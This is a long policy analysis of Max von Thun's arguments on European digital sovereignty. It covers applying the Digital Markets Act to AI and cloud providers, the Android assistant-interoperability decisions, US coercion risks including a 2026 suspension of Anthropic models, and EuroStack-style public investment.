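# Max von Thun on European Digital Sovereignty, the Digital Markets Act and Public AI Infrastructure

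## Who Max von Thun is and what the Digital Markets Act does

Max von Thun directs Open Markets Institute Europe, the Brussels arm of a US research and advocacy group that opposes concentrated corporate power. He previously advised UK parliamentarians on economic policy, ran research at the Centre for Entrepreneurs and consulted for companies on technology and competition rules in Britain and the EU, according to the Open Markets Institute's profile *Max von Thun*. The European arm dates from 2026, and some of his articles still give his earlier title, Director of Europe and Transatlantic Partnerships. The institute's case against monopoly goes beyond prices. In *Welcome to the Nexus*, von Thun (2026) argues that concentrated corporate power is inefficient, holds back innovation, undermines individual freedom and endangers democracy.

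Several of von Thun's examples are political. He writes that Elon Musk has used X to influence debate in Germany, Spain and the UK, and that the billionaire Vincent Bolloré uses a media empire to promote a political agenda in France. Bolloré is French, so von Thun cannot be objecting only to foreign owners. On this view, replacing an American monopoly with a European one would solve at most half the problem.

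He therefore argues that Europe should enforce its competition rules, above all the Digital Markets Act (DMA), against the largest firms in AI and cloud computing. He also wants Europe to invest in alternatives to US technology, which is also the aim of EuroStack, a movement to build European capacity from chips to applications. Finally, he thinks Europe should resist the push to loosen digital rules that followed the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took up that push in its "digital omnibus" package of November 2025.

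His main texts of 2024 and 2025 include two that he signed alone and two that he signed with others:

- Early 2024, alone: *EU does not need to wait for the AI Act to act*, in the news outlet Euractiv, which urges Brussels to use the powers over AI companies that it already has.
- March 2024, alone: *To Innovate or to Regulate?* (2024), an essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, on Europe's return to industrial policy (government action to shape what an economy produces).
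- With Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament: "Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle", which appeared in Social Europe and names Donald Trump, Big Tech and Europe's own preoccupation with competitiveness as the threats.
- With Audrey Stienon, who manages the institute's work on industrial policy: *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, in the journal TechREG Chronicle, which argues against framing AI policy as a race to win.

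The institute also issues its own statements. One from June 2026, *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, quotes von Thun, but only the quotation can safely be attributed to him.

### How the Digital Markets Act works

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms without first requiring proof of abuse. It has applied since May 2023, and the Commission enforces it. Its stated aim is to keep digital markets fair and "contestable", meaning that rivals can enter and challenge the leading firms.

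The DMA can apply only to ten types of "core platform services": cloud computing, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, search engines, online advertising, social networks, messaging, video sharing and online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores). Other types of service are not covered, however large they grow, and adding a type to the list requires new legislation. The list does not include foundation models, the large AI models on which many other products run, but the DMA's duties do apply to AI features within a service it already covers.

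A company that provides a listed service becomes a "gatekeeper" if it meets three conditions. Each condition has numerical thresholds, and a company that reaches them has to explain why it should not count as a gatekeeper.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
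| Important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the only gatekeeper below the turnover threshold in the first row and qualified on market value instead, according to *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

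A company that reaches all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, which means formally deciding that the duties apply. The company can argue that its service is not a real gateway despite meeting the thresholds. Microsoft did so successfully for its search engine Bing, Apple for iMessage and Samsung for its browser, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

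The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds but meets the three conditions in substance. It must first run a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months, and weigh evidence on factors such as network effects, switching costs and the company's strength in neighbouring markets. It has taken this route for the two largest cloud services in the EU, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. In June 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), took the provisional view that both are gatekeepers although neither meets the thresholds. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported that the final decision was still in draft at the start of October.

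Designation applies to particular services, not to everything a company does. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 services from seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon was listed for its marketplace and its advertising business, and Microsoft for LinkedIn and Windows. The Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* puts the number of digital platforms operating in the EU at some 10,000, so this is a very small group. Companies can have a service removed from the list, as Meta did with Facebook Marketplace in April 2025.

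From the day the Commission lists a service, its owner has six months to comply. The first six gatekeepers, which the Commission named on 6 September 2023, therefore had until March 2024. The duties run to several pages of the DMA's text, and the main ones are these:

- A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the user consents. Nor may it use the non-public data of its business customers to compete against them.
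- It may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies.
- It must let users remove apps, change default settings and take their data elsewhere, and must let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers outside its platform.
- If it runs an operating system or virtual assistant, it must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own products use. This is the DMA's main duty of interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's.
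- If it runs a search engine, it must share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines on fair terms, after making any personal data anonymous.

Several of these duties bind only one or two types of service, so a company with a designated operating system has more to change than a cloud provider does. The Commission is separately investigating whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

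Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and up to 20% if it commits the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to obey a decision. Three non-compliance decisions within eight years count as "systematic" non-compliance. After a further investigation, the Commission may temporarily bar the company from certain acquisitions or order changes to its structure. The Commission describes forcing a company to sell part of its business as a last resort.

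The first two fines under the Digital Markets Act were low. In 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting targeted advertising. Both companies appealed. CSIS puts the maximum daily penalty for Apple at roughly €50 million, which implies turnover of about €1 billion a day. Apple's fine was therefore worth about half a day's sales, or around 0.14% of a year's, against a ceiling of 10%. Ten days of maximum daily penalties would have cost it as much. The threat of daily penalties probably influences companies of this size more than the fines do, and both Apple and Meta changed their terms while they faced that threat.

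### Competition law and the AI Act

Ordinary EU competition law applies after the fact. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, but size alone is not illegal, so an authority has to show that a company dominates a market and has abused that position. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) distinguishes this approach from the DMA, which targets platform size and gatekeeping as such. If a gatekeeper ranks its own shopping service first, the Commission has to show that it did so, but not that anyone was worse off.

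A few online platforms became dominant during the 2010s while competition cases dragged on. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, describes the wish for a faster instrument as a major justification for the DMA. The older competition law still applies alongside the DMA, and von Thun wants the EU to use both.

How much time the DMA saves depends on how the Commission designates a gatekeeper. If the numerical thresholds are enough to designate a company, the Commission can go from notification to binding duties in about eight months. Otherwise, it has to build a case from evidence, much as a competition authority would. It opened the AWS and Azure investigations on 18 November 2025. Even if it reaches a final decision exactly a year later, the duties would bind only from May 2027.

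Rules that apply in advance also risk forbidding harmless conduct, and critics say the DMA has drawbacks of this kind. CSIS reports that gatekeepers have delayed new features in Europe while they work out how to comply, and finds little evidence so far of a measurable gain for European innovation. Its estimate of the cost to the five American gatekeepers, 8 to 13% of their EU revenue, is weaker than it looks because it assumes they spend 1% of global revenue on compliance and lumps the DMA together with a separate law on online content. On the other side, the European Commission cites a Mozilla report that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany once Apple had to offer users a choice of browser. The change did affect users' behaviour, though a doubling from a small base may not trouble Apple much. The Commission, which enforces the DMA itself, reviewed the law in 2026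 and concluded that it had worked and needed no revision for now, according to *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instead regulates the risks that AI systems pose to people's health, safety and rights. Its requirements depend mainly on what a system can do and what people use it for. A start-up with ten employees that sells software for sorting job applications can therefore fall under the AI Act, although the DMA would not apply to that company. A dominant company could meet every requirement of the AI Act without losing any market power.

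In his Euractiv article, von Thun gives the EU credit for the AI Act but objects to waiting for it. Under the timetable as it stood in early 2024, duties for general-purpose models would start in mid-2025 at the earliest, and most others from mid-2026. Meanwhile, he argues, a handful of companies were already using their hold over computing, data and talent to take control of AI, partly by tying potential challengers to themselves through exclusive partnerships and investments. His complaint about the delay is fair, but the Act's different purpose gives him a stronger argument, because the Act would not have addressed those partnerships even if it had been in full force from the first day.

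### The layers of AI production

Von Thun treats AI as a chain of industries, each supplying the next. The chain starts with chips, the specialised processors that do the calculations. Cloud companies install them by the thousand in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train models on data, meaning very large collections of text, images and other material. Applications such as chatbots, coding tools and phone assistants then use the models.

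One company can be strong in several layers because what it owns in one is useful in the next. Google, the clearest case, designs chips, runs one of the three largest cloud services, collects search data on a scale few others can match, and trains the Gemini models. It also owns Android, which it can use to offer Gemini to phone users. A rival that has only a good model must rent or negotiate for most of the rest, sometimes from a company that sells a competing model.

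A large cloud business helps a company offer AI, and offering AI can also bring it more cloud customers. The European Commission provisionally found that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

Owning one layer gives a company a good chance in the next but doesn't guarantee success, so somebody has to check whether it succeeded. Microsoft owns Windows, a designated service, yet it persuaded the Commission that Bing is not a gateway. When the Commission designates a company that misses the DMA's thresholds, it may take into account whether that company can use its position in one business to gain ground in another. But it has to designate services one at a time, while much of the advantage that worries von Thun comes from owning several of them together.

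## How he would apply the Digital Markets Act to AI and cloud services

In his early 2024 Euractiv article, von Thun argued that Brussels should apply ordinary competition law and the DMA to AI without waiting for the AI Act. He expected an AI race led by the largest technology companies to worsen disinformation, surveillance advertising and the erosion of copyright and privacy, partly because those companies would carry their existing business models into AI.

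The DMA was awkward to apply to AI and cloud services because it listed cloud computing but not foundation models, and the Commission had not designated any cloud provider. Foundation models and cloud computing matter to von Thun because so much else depends on them. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes a passage in which he and his colleague Daniel Hanley argue that many AI applications may compete with one another while all relying on the same concentrated supply of models, cloud computing, chips and data.

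### What the institute asked for

The Open Markets Institute's submission to the first review of the DMA, for a consultation that closed in September 2025, gives the most detailed version of the programme. The institute's summary of it, *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, names no author, so the requests below are the institute's, although von Thun runs the office that sent them.

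| What the Commission would have to do | Requests on cloud | Requests on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designate companies and enforce existing duties | Designate AWS, Azure and Google Cloud; stop them using customers' commercial data to develop their own services; make data portable | Designate companies that run assistants and chatbots, such as Apple, Amazon and OpenAI; stop gatekeepers combining data across services to train models, or making people sign up to an AI service to use another one; make data portable |
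| Investigate, then update the duties | Interoperability, fair terms of access, tying (making customers take one product to get another) and self-preference | Interoperability of AI models; tying that involves no sign-up |
| Investigate, then propose a change in the law | None | Add foundation models to the list, then designate the largest developers |

Designation is the quickest option, but it would achieve less than the institute's list suggests, for example on the use of personal data to train models. Gatekeepers need users' consent before they combine personal data across services, and users often refuse. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) puts refusals above 45% for some gatekeepers and as high as 90% in some cases. However, Kirkwood reports that Meta argued at a 2025 compliance workshop that it had either kept personal data out of its training material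 or altered it so that it no longer counted as personal. If Meta is right, the consent rule doesn't apply to the training.

Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and several coauthors, whose work Kirkwood discusses, point out that the ban on compulsory sign-ups also has a gap, because it applies only between core platform services. A gatekeeper could still make people register with its chatbot before they use its search engine, unless the chatbot counts as a core platform service. The institute lists this ban among the duties that the Commission could apply immediately, but the Commission would first have to decide how to classify chatbots under the Act.

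Updating the duties takes longer, though the Commission can do it without a full legislative process. After a market investigation, it can adopt a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The act can extend an existing duty to another type of service, but it can't create an entirely new one. Cloud computing needs such an extension because the DMA's main interoperability duty doesn't cover it, the duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, and the ban on self-preference covers only ranking. Even after designation, AWS could make its own database run better on its servers than a competitor's database.

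Adding foundation models to the list would take longest. The Commission has up to 18 months to investigate, and Parliament and the governments would then have to agree on a law. The DMA took about 21 months from proposal to adoption. If the Commission began in January 2027, used all its time and then matched that pace, the duties would not apply until about the end of 2030. Von Thun's objection to waiting for the AI Act applies even more strongly here.

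### Taking ChatGPT through the test

The rules that apply to ChatGPT depend on how it is categorised. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and the wider risks of big platforms. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million. They think a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched" but would be a heavier test.

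OpenAI is easily large enough to qualify as a gatekeeper under the DMA. Investors who bought its shares in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion, well above the threshold of €75 billion. Its search service alone has three and a half times the 45 million users that the DMA requires.

It is harder to classify ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that handles requests or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls physical devices. ChatGPT fits this definition when it books a table through another company's app, but arguably not when it drafts a letter or explains a tax form, because it isn't giving access to another service. OpenAI could argue that most people use it for tasks like drafting and explaining, and the Commission could reply that the definition depends on what the software can do. Treating ChatGPT as a search engine would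 be simpler, since the Commission has already done so under the DSA and the two laws define search engines in nearly the same words.

The choice of category also changes who counts as a "business user", and the DMA requires at least 10,000 of them a year. For a search engine, business users are businesses whose websites appear in its index, and ChatGPT would surely have enough. For a virtual assistant, they are developers who offer their software through it. A law firm that drafts contracts with ChatGPT would not count. Nor would a start-up that builds its product directly on OpenAI's models, even though it may depend on OpenAI more than anyone else does. The exclusion of such start-ups is the best argument for adding foundation models to the DMA's list of core platform services.

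As a search engine, ChatGPT would still be too new for the numerical presumption, which requires the user numbers to hold for three financial years. OpenAI launched the search function in October 2024, so the third full year ends in December 2027. Before then, the Commission would have to build a case from evidence, as it is doing for AWS and Azure. It could also use a lighter DMA procedure for companies whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. This procedure imposes only some duties, including data portability. It looks like a better fit for ChatGPT than full designation, though the institute's summary does not mention it.

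There was no sign of a DMA case against ChatGPT by early December 2026. In July, *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who called a "gatekeeper" designation possible. But the spokesperson was also talking about the gaming platform Roblox, and the Commission designated both under the DSA a month later, so the remark was probably about that law.

### Whether AI needs its own category

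The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that AI was the most common theme in responses to the DMA review. Many small companies, civil society groups and academics thought that AI functions already fit existing categories such as search engines and operating systems. Others wanted a new category. Open Future, in *Our submission to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2025), joined the institute in asking for foundation models to become a core platform service. Gatekeepers warned that widening the law too early would hurt innovation.

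Slaughter and May report that some respondents opposed any intervention because they saw strong competition in AI. In a submission to the same review, Carugati (2025) advised the Commission to monitor cloud and generative AI before extending the DMA to them.

OpenAI's growth complicates von Thun's 2024 warning that a few giants were co-opting their challengers. OpenAI had no phone operating system or established search engine, while Google had both, yet it has since won more than 150 million European users. It did so with Microsoft's money and computing power, which supports his point about partnerships, but it also became a serious rival to Google. The institute answers that OpenAI and Anthropic are now powerful enough themselves that their models are almost "AI infrastructure" for businesses. That may be true, but it is a different complaint from the one about incumbents, and a market whose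 leaders have changed within a few years is weak evidence of an entrenched position. The case is stronger for cloud computing, where the same companies have led for many years.

Another difficulty is that "AI" covers several kinds of service. ICLE, a US research centre that is usually sceptical of rules like the DMA, describes assistants and agents that may reshape web browsing, search and online shopping at once. It also sees them as a potentially significant source of competitive power. This is close to the institute's own view, and the two disagree mostly about what to do. A single AI category would put very different products under one set of duties, so the institute's narrower request, to list foundation models, is easier to defend.

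Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition scholar whom Kirkwood cites, opposes a generative AI category because most of the DMA's duties would not suit a standalone AI service. For instance, the limits on combining data would apply only after the developer had trained the model. Her point about timing is persuasive for existing models but less so for the new ones developers keep training. She also expects some companies to withhold features from Europe. She would rather enforce the current duties and designate cloud services or virtual assistants, and the institute also wants both steps.

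In April 2026 the Commission sided with those urging caution, deciding that the DMA needed no revision and that it would rely on existing tools for AI. Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA* notes that the Commission left open both designating AI services as virtual assistants and creating a new category. In reply, von Thun accused the Commission of "insisting on business as usual" and argued that the law would work only if the EU regularly updated it. In the rest of the reply, issued in its own name, the Open Markets Institute praised the DMA's early results but complained that the Commission had called AI a priority without committing to any concrete measure. It again asked the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

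### Rival assistants on Android

By then, the Commission was already applying the DMA to AI through Android, Google's phone software. Most people carry one phone, so an AI company needs access to that device to offer a phone assistant. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and Google's Gemini has had almost exclusive use of several important functions on those phones.

On 16 July 2026, eleven days before its deadline, the European Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must open Android to competitors. *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, which cover how a user calls up an assistant, what the assistant can see, what it can do in other apps and how much of the phone's computing power it can use. For example, a user could ask a rival assistant to read a shopping list in one app and order the items in a supermarket's app, while doing something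 else on the phone. Google must offer this access free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and must give competitors new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them.

The Open Markets Institute had welcomed the draft measures and called Google's privacy and security objections overstated and part of a longstanding playbook of dominant technology firms. The Commission took the objections more seriously, and its final decision lets Google restrict five of the 11 features to assistants that pass a certification process. Those five include the ability to operate other apps and to draw on data stored in them.

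Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that these are almost exactly the features that matter most to a competitor. Google helps to define the criteria, approves the outside certifiers and can temporarily suspend an assistant it believes is harming users. Some criteria, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are vague. In an earlier iPhone decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits from interoperability.

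The institute was probably too quick to dismiss the security concern. Software that can read messages and operate other apps can do far more damage than a badly made pair of headphones, so some screening seems reasonable. Letting Google help run it is harder to justify, because Google gains from every rival that fails. However, the decision limits Google's ability to obstruct rivals by barring it from adding commercial conditions and requiring each assessment to finish within four weeks.

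Even so, the Android decision is good evidence for von Thun's original argument. The Commission acted in less than six months, without creating a new category or designating an AI company. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper on the draft, called the intervention "substantive and well-targeted". But Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Europeans will therefore get most of the benefit about a year after the mid-2026 date that von Thun considered too late for the AI Act. The decision also doesn't cover iPhones, and the institute wants the Commission to extend equivalent measures to them.

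A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function are eligible. OpenAI could therefore benefit from the DMA as a challenger to Google while the institute asks the Commission to regulate OpenAI as a gatekeeper. The two positions are compatible, but the Commission would have to be careful not to weaken Google's strongest challenger after spending years trying to open Google up to competition.

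### The cloud cases

The DMA fits cloud computing badly because its thresholds count the people who use a service, whereas cloud companies sell mainly to businesses. Someone who watches a film or checks a bank balance may be relying on AWS without knowing it. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls this problem the "platform-pipeline mismatch".

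In June 2026 the European Commission got round the problem by assessing market power directly. In its preliminary findings, it cited the turnover of AWS and Azure, investment that seemed to have significantly outpaced competitors', high switching costs and many years at the top of the market. In an Open Markets Institute statement, von Thun called the step a "landmark decision" and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers, locking out competitors and extracting rents from European businesses and governments. Michelle Nie, formerly of the institute, adds in Kirkwood's article that cloud providers can use data from the businesses that rely on them to compete against those businesses, and can impose disproportionate conditions on customers who want to leave.

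Both companies objected, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the institute had also called for all three companies to be included. Past market leadership may justify leaving Google out, but the omission is harder to reconcile with the Commission's emphasis on AI, where Google is at least as strong as Amazon.

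Amazon argued that the EU already regulates cloud services through the Data Act, which makes it easier to switch providers and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. This objection has some force against the institute's request for data portability, much of which the Data Act should already provide, but little against the complaints about tying and self-preference, which the Act does not address.

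The DMA's current duties do not address them well either. In its reply to the April review, the institute, citing its own publication "Taming the Hyperscalers", said that the EU must adapt the duties before it can apply them effectively to cloud providers. The Commission's separate investigation into that question will finish in May 2027 if it takes the full 18 months. That investigation may matter more than the designations, because without new duties Amazon and Microsoft would have fairly little to change.

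The designations are late, since Stan had reported a plan to decide in November. On 6 December 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said the EU would name both services, but the Commission had still not done so. Neither company will therefore face the duties before June 2027.

### Fear of US retaliation

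The institute suspects that politics is slowing enforcement. In its reply to the April review, it cited "recent credible reports" that the Commission was already delaying DMA decisions for fear of retaliation from the Trump administration, but did not identify the decisions. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative publicly named SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept up what it called discrimination against US service providers.

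Later in 2026, the Commission issued the Google decisions on time and moved against the cloud businesses of two of America's largest companies, which does not suggest paralysis. It may have become more careful about its methods, since the procedure it used against Google cannot lead to a fine. But that procedure is also quick and well suited to technical questions, so the choice proves little. The delay of a few weeks in the cloud cases also proves little, because it could have ordinary legal causes. If the draft decisions are still pending in the spring, the institute's suspicion will be much harder to dismiss.

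## Public investment and European alternatives to US technology

Enforcing the DMA could make it easier for a European business to leave an American cloud provider, but the business also needs another provider to switch to. Von Thun wants governments to help build the alternatives, and he has also written a good deal about how such help goes wrong.

### Industrial policy and national champions

In his March 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, von Thun defines industrial policy to include subsidies and state investment, as well as competition law and digital regulation when governments use them to favour domestic companies. Under this definition the DMA can be industrial policy, so Europe doesn't have to choose between regulating and investing. But the definition fits poorly with the rest of the essay, much of which criticises governments for bending rules to favour domestic companies.

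The public money he describes was modest and came mostly from national governments:

- **EU:** close to €3 billion for public computing, start-ups and industrial use of AI, in a package of January 2024. Von Thun notes that much of the package restated existing initiatives.
- **Seven member states together:** up to €1.2 billion in aid for cloud projects at 19 companies, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and SAP.
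- **France:** €1.5 billion in 2018, the same again in 2021 and over €1 billion in 2023, when President Macron also tried to steer €7 billion of private money into AI.
- **Germany:** close to €500 million for 2024.
- **Spain:** €600 million for 2021 to 2023.

His main worry was that governments would spend such money on "national champions", domestic companies that a state favours in the hope that they will compete worldwide. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, reportedly after heavy lobbying by the start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become an investor in and adviser to Mistral. The attempt failed, but von Thun feared a race in which each country protects its own favourites, well-connected companies benefit and markets become more concentrated. France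 and Germany already accounted for nearly four-fifths of approved state aid. As a remedy, he suggested more EU-level funding, which member states had so far opposed.

Von Thun was largely right about the champions. Aleph Alpha later stopped trying to compete with the leading developers. Mistral agreed to distribute its models through Microsoft's cloud in February 2024, less than three months after the fight over the AI Act. Von Thun also cites Germany's promise of €10 billion to Intel for a chip factory, a project Intel cancelled in 2025.

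The January 2024 package also opened the EU's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. Von Thun thought this could help European alternatives emerge, but he objected to the package's "unreserved endorsement" of generative AI and large language models, which need large amounts of data and are favoured by the largest firms. A start-up that uses free public computing to train a smaller version of what Google already sells is competing where Google is strongest. This concern is reasonable, but he gives it a single sentence and does not say which other kinds of AI he would fund. It has also become harder to act on, because general-purpose models are now so widely used that Europe would have to buy them from others if it did not build its own.

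### Dependence as a means of coercion

After Trump returned to office in 2025, von Thun put more weight on security. With two co-authors, von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev, in *Doubling Down, not Backing Down*, called the largest technology companies political actors that directly threaten European sovereignty. He developed the point in a chapter of *Musk, Power, and the EU*, a book that Alemanno and Veraldi (2025) edited for the legal site Verfassungsblog, and in *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025), his article with Schaake. Between them, the two texts describe these threats:

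| What Europe relies on | Who could exploit it | What they could do, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The US government | Make access conditional, to win concessions on trade, tax, security or the regulation of US technology firms |
| Advanced chips from Nvidia | The US government | Restrict sales, to win similar concessions or hold back Europe's technology sector |
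| Search and social media from Google, Meta and X | The owners, alone or at the government's request | Distort what Europeans see, to influence elections and lawmaking |
| New products from US technology companies | The companies | Withhold them from Europe, to discourage enforcement |

Von Thun's precedents vary in quality. The US has used export controls to restrict China's access to chips, but China is a rival. He also cites a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to some EU countries, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025 before companies had to comply. He writes that Musk reportedly threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellite network, but in the Reuters report he cites, the threat came from the US government, which was negotiating with Ukraine over minerals at the time. If the report is accurate, this is a better example than his, because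 it shows a government using a private network to extract a concession from a friendly country.

Von Thun's June 2026 Guardian article, *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech*, gives a stronger example. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands, lost her credit cards and her accounts with US companies overnight when the Trump administration sanctioned her in 2025 for her work at the court. In this case, Washington did use everyday services to put pressure on a European. But cutting off a whole continent would be a much larger step, and it would cost American companies a great deal of revenue.

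Von Thun proposes responding with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 EU law that applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change an EU or national policy. The EU can respond with duties, exclusion from public contracts, limits on investment or the withdrawal of intellectual property rights. He prefers this to bargaining over the DMA, because politicised enforcement would support Trump's claim that the rules target Americans. But a government that excludes AWS from public contracts needs another provider, so the credibility of that threat depends on the alternatives available.

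### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials cited national security without giving details. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

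A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Politicians as far apart as French centrist Gabriel Attal and Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for European AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The EU then had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported.

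Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved organisations based in the US. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later obtained Mythos 5 for defensive use but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

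The episode showed that the US government can cut Europeans off from a leading AI model within hours, but not that it would do so to extract something from Europe. The government made no public demand of the EU, and American customers lost access too. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The case also does not fit von Thun's picture of an "unholy alliance" between technology owners and the US state, since Anthropic publicly objected to the order, though it obeyed.

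That should worry Europeans more, because it means a supplier's goodwill does not protect them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes US control of such models as volatile. The Anti-Coercion Instrument is of little use against volatility, because it applies only to attempts to change European policy. Neither the DMA nor a European cloud provider hosting Anthropic's models would have helped, since the order applied to the models themselves. Europe would have needed a comparable model that Washington could not withdraw.

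### What EuroStack proposes

EuroStack is the best-known plan for building such alternatives. In a 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, the economist Francesca Bria and colleagues divided digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud computing, software, and data and AI. They argued that Europe needs capacity in all of them and estimated that building it would cost about €300 billion over a decade.

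In March 2025 around 100 companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, sent the Commission a letter in support of EuroStack. Above all, they wanted public bodies to be required to buy part of their technology from European suppliers, which they argued would give private companies a reason to invest. They also asked for an infrastructure fund, but the purchasing rule was more distinctive and needs much less new public money.

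Von Thun and Schaake briefly endorsed EuroStack, writing that it "should be viewed as a key step" in defending Europe's ability to act independently. They did not endorse the €300 billion, the seven layers or a duty to buy European. In the Verfassungsblog chapter, von Thun says he does not explore how Europe could build an alternative in the longer term. In his writing of 2024 and 2025, he gives reasons for public investment and warns about how to spend the money, but he offers no budget or design for public AI infrastructure.

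### Why he thinks investment and enforcement need each other

In *Europe’s tech deregulation destined to backfire*, written in December 2025, von Thun (2025) describes one camp that wants tougher regulation of the largest companies and another that wants massive investment. He supports both and argues that each needs the other. He expects regulators to struggle to govern companies that are "too big to care" if there are no credible local alternatives, and says money for European technology will be wasted or end up with the US giants unless enforcement is strong.

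For example, a start-up might receive one euro of public money to train an AI model and spend 60 cents on computing and 40 cents on staff and data. If it rents the computing from AWS, all 60 cents go to Amazon, which spends some of that on chips. This is the likely route, since by von Thun's figures the EU relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing.

Much of the money spent at a European data centre would still leave Europe. The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €11 billion in one. According to Table.Media's *Tech sovereignty package* (2026), €2.5 billion of that pays for construction and the rest for IT infrastructure. At that ratio, and leaving aside running costs and profit, about 46 of the start-up's 60 cents would pay for equipment. Much of that would go to Nvidia, because no European company makes a comparable AI chip.

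The start-up may then have to sell its model through an American cloud company that offers a competing one, or it may sell itself to a larger firm, as Skype and the British AI laboratory DeepMind did. The investors profit, but the buyer gains control of expertise that the public helped pay for.

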